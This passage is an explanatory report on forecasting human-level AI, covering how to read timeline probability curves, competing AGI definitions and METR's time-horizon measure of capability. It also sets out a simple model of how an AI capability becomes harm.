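# Why the arrival of human-level AI is hard to predict, and why current AI can still be dangerous

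## What an AGI forecast is and what makes an AI system dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, such as writing, programming, analysis and planning, but not physical labour. Definitions differ enough to move a forecast by decades, so a date means little unless the forecaster states which definition they used. AI companies, investors and governments all have reasons to want such a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes the question of when AGI will arrive as having moved from speculation to active policy concern.

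AI can be dangerous before it reaches human level, and assessing that danger takes different evidence from forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. The danger depends on what a particular system can do, where it runs, who uses it and what could stop it from causing harm.

### How to read a timeline

Forecasters call a prediction of AGI's arrival a timeline. The word suggests a schedule with one entry on it, but a proper timeline is a curve. Let T be the unknown date on which the chosen event happens. For every date t, the forecaster gives the probability that the event has happened by then:

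F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve can never fall as t moves later, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. It levels off at 100%, or somewhere below if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. Here are five points from the curve of an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 34% |
| 2035 | 50% |
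| 2045 | 74% |
| 2070 | 90% |

This forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2035, and a 90% chance by the end of 2070. The 50% year, 2035, is the median date.

If a newspaper summarized this forecast as "AGI in 2035", readers wouldn't learn about the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives within two years, which might matter a great deal to a government, or the 26% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2045. Another forecaster, with a 10% year of 2033 and a 90% year of 2038, would get the same headline despite holding a very different view. Taken literally, the headline is also almost certainly wrong by this forecast. The original curve rises 16 points over the three years from the end of 2032 to the end of 2035, so the calendar year 2035 gets only about 5%.

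The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. The invented curve is steepest between 2028 and 2032, at about six percentage points a year, so its mode falls several years before its median. A reporter who quotes the mode one year and the median the next will announce a delay even if the forecaster has changed nothing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes something similar, saying that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. It also disputes press reports that the group had been confident of 2027, and says its members could never confidently predict a specific year.

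Averages cause a different problem. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked groups of experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a median of 2040 for the 50% year, but an average of 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the average a lot, and no one could offset them by picking a year in the past. That is a good reason to report medians. But each person's 50% year is the median of their own forecast, and 2040 is the median of those years, so it doesn't measure how unsure any one respondent was.

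Forecasters sometimes publish probabilities for several dates. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. This is a narrower milestone than AGI, defined as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its mathematical model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, and that Halstead lowered both because they felt too confident. Halstead's median is therefore before 2030, but the forecast leaves a 20% chance that no Automated Coder will exist by January 2035.

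### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many AGI timelines assume that research will continue. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the answers don't account for a world war or an economic collapse that shuts down laboratories. Sarma and colleagues likewise assume, for most of their analysis, that investment and technical improvement will continue at some rate. They note that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could make that assumption false.

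A conditional forecast has the form P(T ≤ t | C), the chance of arrival by t given that condition C holds. How much difference can C make? Go back to the invented forecaster, and suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If nobody does, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 70%. If somebody does, it is 20%. The overall figure weights the two cases:

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

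A forecaster can consistently give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if progress is not slowed, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 overall. Quoting the 70% figure without its condition would misstate the forecast. The condition also affects the median year, which for this forecaster could be as early as 2032 assuming no slowdown, even though the overall median is 2035.

Forecasts are also often conditional on AGI arriving at all. Suppose the invented forecaster sees an 8% chance that AGI never arrives. The chance of arrival by 2045 is then 74% overall, but about 80% (74 divided by 92) assuming AGI does arrive. Müller and Bostrom let their respondents answer "never", but an average arrival year has to leave those answers out because they aren't numbers.

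Even professional forecasters can lose track of the conditions on their forecasts. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, while some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite. The group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a different question from when AGI will arrive, though arguably a better one for engineers because it keeps technology apart from politics. Conditions of this sort usually remove delays, so a reader who misses them will tend to expect AGI too soon.

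Stating conditions can also make a forecast more useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given only a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether their own actions would change it. They want forecasters to say how the forecast changes under different policies and levels of investment.

### The systems that exist now

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model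 further by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't.

Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), developers therefore lack a blueprint of the system's internal logic, and its behaviour is harder to predict than that of ordinary engineered products. This makes it difficult both to forecast what the next model will be able to do and to rule out harmful behaviour in the present one.

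Computing power, or compute, is easier to measure. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and many forecasts rely on that steady growth. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to compare what the models can do.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a terminal for running commands, and software that lets it pursue a goal through many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier systems because they act directly on their surroundings. An agent that gets a command wrong may run it before the user sees it, while a chatbot would only display it.

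The strongest AI systems of December 2026 have very uneven abilities, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". They converse fluently in many languages and write working software. As early as July 2025, models reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical skills that could be misused, and that they have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold.

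Current models are weaker at consistency and visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested leading models on elementary tasks. The top ones solved at least 99.3% of the task families on at least one of four tries, but no model got above 92.4% when it had to succeed on every try. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% on questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, against 71.3% for people. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of that gap is only indicative.

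### From a capability to a harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), defines it almost the same way, with an emphasis on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $10,000, but few people would find these equally acceptable, and mature industries don't either. Touzet and colleagues looked at five such industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each backs up its probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events it considers unacceptable. Multiplication is therefore a first approximation,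 but it shows that an unlikely harm can be a serious risk if it is large enough.

A high benchmark score isn't enough to determine how likely an AI system is to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues write that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves", and that studies of capability alone often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm would come about. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on four things.

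A model that can find flaws in server software can cause harm only if three other conditions are met. The model, or the person using it, needs access to tools or targets, in this case a network connection and a server whose owner has not yet repaired the flaw. There must also be a harmful aim or an error. A criminal may want to break in, or an agent with a legitimate job may misread its instructions and attack the wrong machine. Finally, the safeguards must be too weak to stop the attempt. These include the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring, limits on what an agent may access, and the server owner's defences.

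The chance of harm is the product of the four, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it are in place:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(access) × P(aim or error) × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model certainly has the ability to cause harm, that half of its installations have the necessary access, that 2% of those encounter a malicious user or a serious error in a given year, and that safeguards fail in 10% of those cases. The chance of harm is then one in 1,000 per installation per year, so a thousand installations would cause about one such harm a year. If every installation had the necessary access, that rate would double, even though the model would be no more capable.

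The four factors affect one another. People tend to give more tools to a system that has done well, so greater ability often brings wider access. Touzet and colleagues warn that published risk estimates tend to neglect these dependencies. Anyone who estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results may get the total badly wrong.

None of the four conditions requires an AI system to be human-level. An attacker looking for a flaw in a server doesn't need a model that can also draft contracts or teach history. Sarma and colleagues therefore hold that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however it is defined, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. Judging how far this is already true requires evidence from actual harm and controlled tests, rather than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

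### The parts of a forecast

An AGI timeline depends on a series of choices, any of which can move the median by years. The forecaster picks an event to predict, gathers measurements of how capable current systems are, and chooses a rule for extending those measurements into the future. The forecaster must also judge whether existing methods are enough or a further discovery is needed, and how the pace might change, since AI may speed up its own development while companies or governments slow it down. Expert opinion fills the gaps in the measurements, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the result. The event has to be defined first because no later step can make up for a vague definition.

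## Competing definitions of human-level AI

### Two questions that should have the same answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Two of the questions were about machines overtaking people at all work. One used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other used full automation of labour (FAOL), which exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

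The 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 69 years apart, even though the two seem to describe the same event. The order is also odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines beat people at every task, they should also beat people at every occupation, so FAOL shouldn't come later than HLMI. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

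Both survey questions included instructions to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. This wording contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Some respondents who read about occupations may still have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, which takes longer than inventing the machines and could explain their later forecasts.

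The questions differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That should make the HLMI date earlier, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain a 69-year gap. Before answering about FAOL, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read the words "every task". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The survey can be cited accurately in support of either a near or a distant date.

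### The milestones other forecasters use

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by human performance in 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

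This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in several respects. The system doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and can cost more than a person. Yet the experts' median year is 2050, slightly later than the survey's date for HLMI. Part of the reason may be that the panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come well after the technology.

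The 2050 median also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, the experts' 75% year is 2065. Treated as one person's forecast, these medians imply a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%), so the unconditional median falls between those years. A footnote in the same article describes the event as a system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

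Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has one question about "weak" AGI and another about a stronger, general kind that also involves robotics. The site must eventually settle each question, so it needs criteria that anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues note that these criteria narrow the target to something easier to achieve than most ideas of AGI, and probably make the forecast dates earlier. The Metaculus median they report, about 2033 as of early 2026, and the survey's 2047 are therefore forecasts of different things.

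The AI Futures Project's milestones mostly concern the work of AI companies. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone extends the Automated Coder's test from programming to research. It is reached when a leading company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. One weakness of the coder and researcher tests is that outsiders can't easily tell when a company has met them.

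| Event | Whom the AI must beat | On what work | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professionals | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers | AI research | Likely in 2027 |
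| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement in this table. TED-AI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in most respects, but its forecasters expect it about two decades sooner. The LEAP experts answered in April and May 2026 and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, so they had seen different evidence. But a gap that large mostly reflects different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they agree on definitions.

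### Attempts at a measurable definition

None of these definitions comes with a test that researchers could run on a new model. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI for rating systems by both performance and generality. A "competent" system outperforms half of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" reaches at least the 99th percentile, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale, which places the chess computer Deep Blue at the virtuoso level among narrow systems and ChatGPT at "emerging", the lowest level for AI, among general ones.

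The scale usefully separated depth from breadth, but it left open how to tell where a given system stands. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), tries to address this by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of those people the system beats on each faculty. So far this is a plan with hypothetical profiles, and the paper reports that good tests are missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The comparison group also sets a lower bar than LEAP's, since a system could beat the typical adult at reasoning without beating a good lawyer at law.

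*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that standard. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

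The main objection is based on that zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that adding up the domains lets strength in one make up for a complete lack of ability in another. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 57%, but a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

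*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can drop the awkward ones after seeing a system's results. But people still had to choose the weights and decide how to adapt human tests to machines, and the definition doesn't require a system to cope with novel conditions. The grading is also partly manual, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

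In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the strongest current models had no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These dates are far earlier than 2047, but they are for a different milestone. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures the abilities of an educated person and doesn't directly predict automation.

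### High peaks and a low floor

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide how to classify systems with uneven abilities. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* showed leading models miscounting objects in pictures.

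The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four close variants. The tasks are simple ones that at least one leading model of mid-2026 had failed and at least three out of four people could solve. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The exam also measures consistency by how often a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times in a row. The same five models average 86% on this measure.

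Some drop is inevitable, because a model that gets each answer right with probability p, independently of the others, has a pⁿ chance of getting n right in a row. With p at 95%, sixteen in a row happens only 44% of the time, though at least one success is practically certain. By this formula, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets 97.8% on a single try, should get sixteen in a row right about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because it gets nearly every prompt right every time and fails a few repeatedly. Its low floor therefore consists mainly of consistent failures on particular prompts, which are easier to plan around than random lapses if the user knows which prompts they are.

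On the exam, people and models failed at different things. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. The exam doesn't show that people do better than models in the worst case, because people tried one prompt from each family only once and weren't asked to repeat it sixteen times. On that single try they scored 90.8%, below the best models.

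Definitions of human-level AI differ in how they treat a system that is very good at its best and poor at its worst. Poor attempts hardly matter in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject a thousand of them and keep the good one. For an agent that pays invoices unsupervised, the worst attempt may matter more than the best. Under the HLMI definition, a single task that machines can't do is enough to rule out HLMI. LEAP's definition allows some weak spots within each occupation, but not failure at an entire occupation. An average across domains can hide a weak spot altogether.

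### The claim that AGI is already here

Some people think AI has already reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, and argue that current systems would have satisfied him. These systems can do many of the intellectual tasks people do, across many fields. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that once we make fair comparisons and stop favouring our own species, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

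*Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger's reply, objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. This seems right, at least for forecasting, because a system can be intelligent in a general way, as most people are, without being able to replace professionals in every office job. Other critics object to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes, since engineers designed the models and know their operating principles. That objection matters more for deciding what intelligence is than for finding out what a system can do.

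Claims of AGI resurfaced in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both had a commercial interest in making the claim. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

The best evidence for their view was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI that preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% with the standard software. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) argues that both results are real, but that the lower score is closer to what the model can do alone, while the higher one reflects the whole system built around it. The ARC Prize team, which ran the test,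 said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the companies dropped this arrangement in April 2026. The revenue sharing now runs until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whether or not AGI has arrived.

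### One system against four definitions

The same system can meet one definition of human-level AI, fail another and be hard to judge by a third. An example is GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in December 2026, judged here by HLMI, LEAP's definition of AGI, the Hendrycks definition and OpenAI's charter. The charter, which Wu quotes, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so it may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

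| Definition | Criterion | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | It is software, and it still fails some easy visual tasks | No |
| LEAP | Commercially available | OpenAI sells access | Yes |
| LEAP | Beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks | Probably not |
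| LEAP | Costs at most five times as much as human labour | No figures covering every occupation | Unknown |
| Hendrycks | Mastery of all ten domains | No official score; GPT-5 had no long-term memory storage | Probably not |
| OpenAI charter | Highly autonomous | GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of realistic office processes | Partly |
| OpenAI charter | Beats people at most economically valuable work | Depends on the meaning of "most" | Disputed |

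The professional and office tests are only indirect evidence on LEAP's criterion, because they measure how much of the work the model completed rather than how many professionals it outperformed. Still, a system that outperformed strong professionals at nearly everything would probably score higher than 59.3%.

Whether an AI's memory is judged to be human-level depends on what counts as part of the system. OpenAI's software let GPT-6 Astra carry its reasoning forward and compress what it had learned about a puzzle. Burnell and colleagues would count such additions, because they think evaluators should test the whole system as people use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses a large working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, and they think this fails for work that takes days or weeks.

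The charter's definition is the easiest of the four to meet, mainly because it is the vaguest. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and the charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. AI systems had met the looser standard of Chen and colleagues by February 2026.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with a perfect definition, human-level AI wouldn't have a single arrival date. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, companies build it into widely used products and workflows. Then it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

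The definitions in this section would be met at different stages of AI development and release. HLMI and FAOL require only that the technology be feasible. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company before anyone else knew about it. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, and a panel must then recognize it as AGI.

The length of each stage is also uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. But the factories took so long because they had to reorganise their work, and software can reach many users before they reorganise theirs.

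The stage that matters depends on the decision. Officials planning for unemployment can adjust their plans as the effects of deployment appear. Those responsible for security have less time, because a dangerous capability can do damage before its developer releases it widely.

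## Measuring how capable current systems are

A forecast of AGI has to start from how capable AI is now. An ordinary benchmark gives a percentage score, which depends on how hard its questions are. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires a scale that remains usable after any single test saturates.

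Forecasters mostly use two such scales. The time horizon converts an AI's successes and failures into hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number.

### How the time horizon works

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete the tasks at which the AI succeeds half the time. The method assumes that a task that takes an expert four hours is usually harder than one that takes four minutes.

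METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The AI then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

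The last step is to fit a curve. METR models the chance that an AI succeeds at a task of length t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit adjusts two numbers for each AI, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

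horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an invented AI attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths:

| Task length | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 46% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has h at about 3.3 hours and β at about 0.88. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is 3.3 × (1/4)^(1/0.88), or roughly 40 minutes. The same AI's horizon is therefore more than three hours or well under one, depending on how reliable it has to be. Both figures come from the fitted curve, and none of the AI's tasks took 3.3 hours or 40 minutes.

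A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Similarly, a 50% horizon refers to the average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

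### Results near the top of the scale

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The first four rows below come from that release. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had overstated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
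|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals for the last two systems are so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper ends of both intervals are longer than any task in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

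Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.83, and the same formula would then give a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. One of the method's main authors at METR says measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. This is a problem for forecasting automation, because the same author thinks some work is worth handing over to AI only at success rates of 98% or more.

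METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult.

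### Uncertain task lengths and a sensitive curve

In March 2026, METR analysed its own method and identified the choice of tasks as the most important source of error, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction. For example, in the January update, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also shortened, from 165 days to 131.

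The human times are also uncertain, especially for the long tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest systems. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of all tasks in the set had no valid human time. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since some count as very long only because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

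METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which probably pushes horizons the other way. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the original study, reports that some people gave up, some handed in a wrong answer and others hit the eight-hour limit. If several people run out of time on a task and one finishes in six hours, six hours is probably too low an estimate of its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

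An AI's measured time horizon also depends on what help people have with the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different benchmark, assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI, while METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter and the AI gets a shorter horizon.

The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail easy ones. To fit those failures, the curve has to be flatter everywhere, which moves the 50% point of a strong system to longer tasks. When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.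 Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question whether equal multiples of time represent equal amounts of progress. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. It doesn't challenge the overall exponential growth in time horizons.

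METR concedes much of the criticism about its small sample. An author discussing the method's limits explains that METR did only enough work to get a sufficiently robust result, because writing tasks and timing people were both very expensive. On this view, the sample was adequate for its main purpose, finding the rate of improvement. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in individual lengths hardly change the slope of the overall trend. But the author also says that the shortage of longer tasks is becoming a problem, and that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

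The outside reanalysis mostly supports this defence. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remained untested.

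### Tidy tasks and real work

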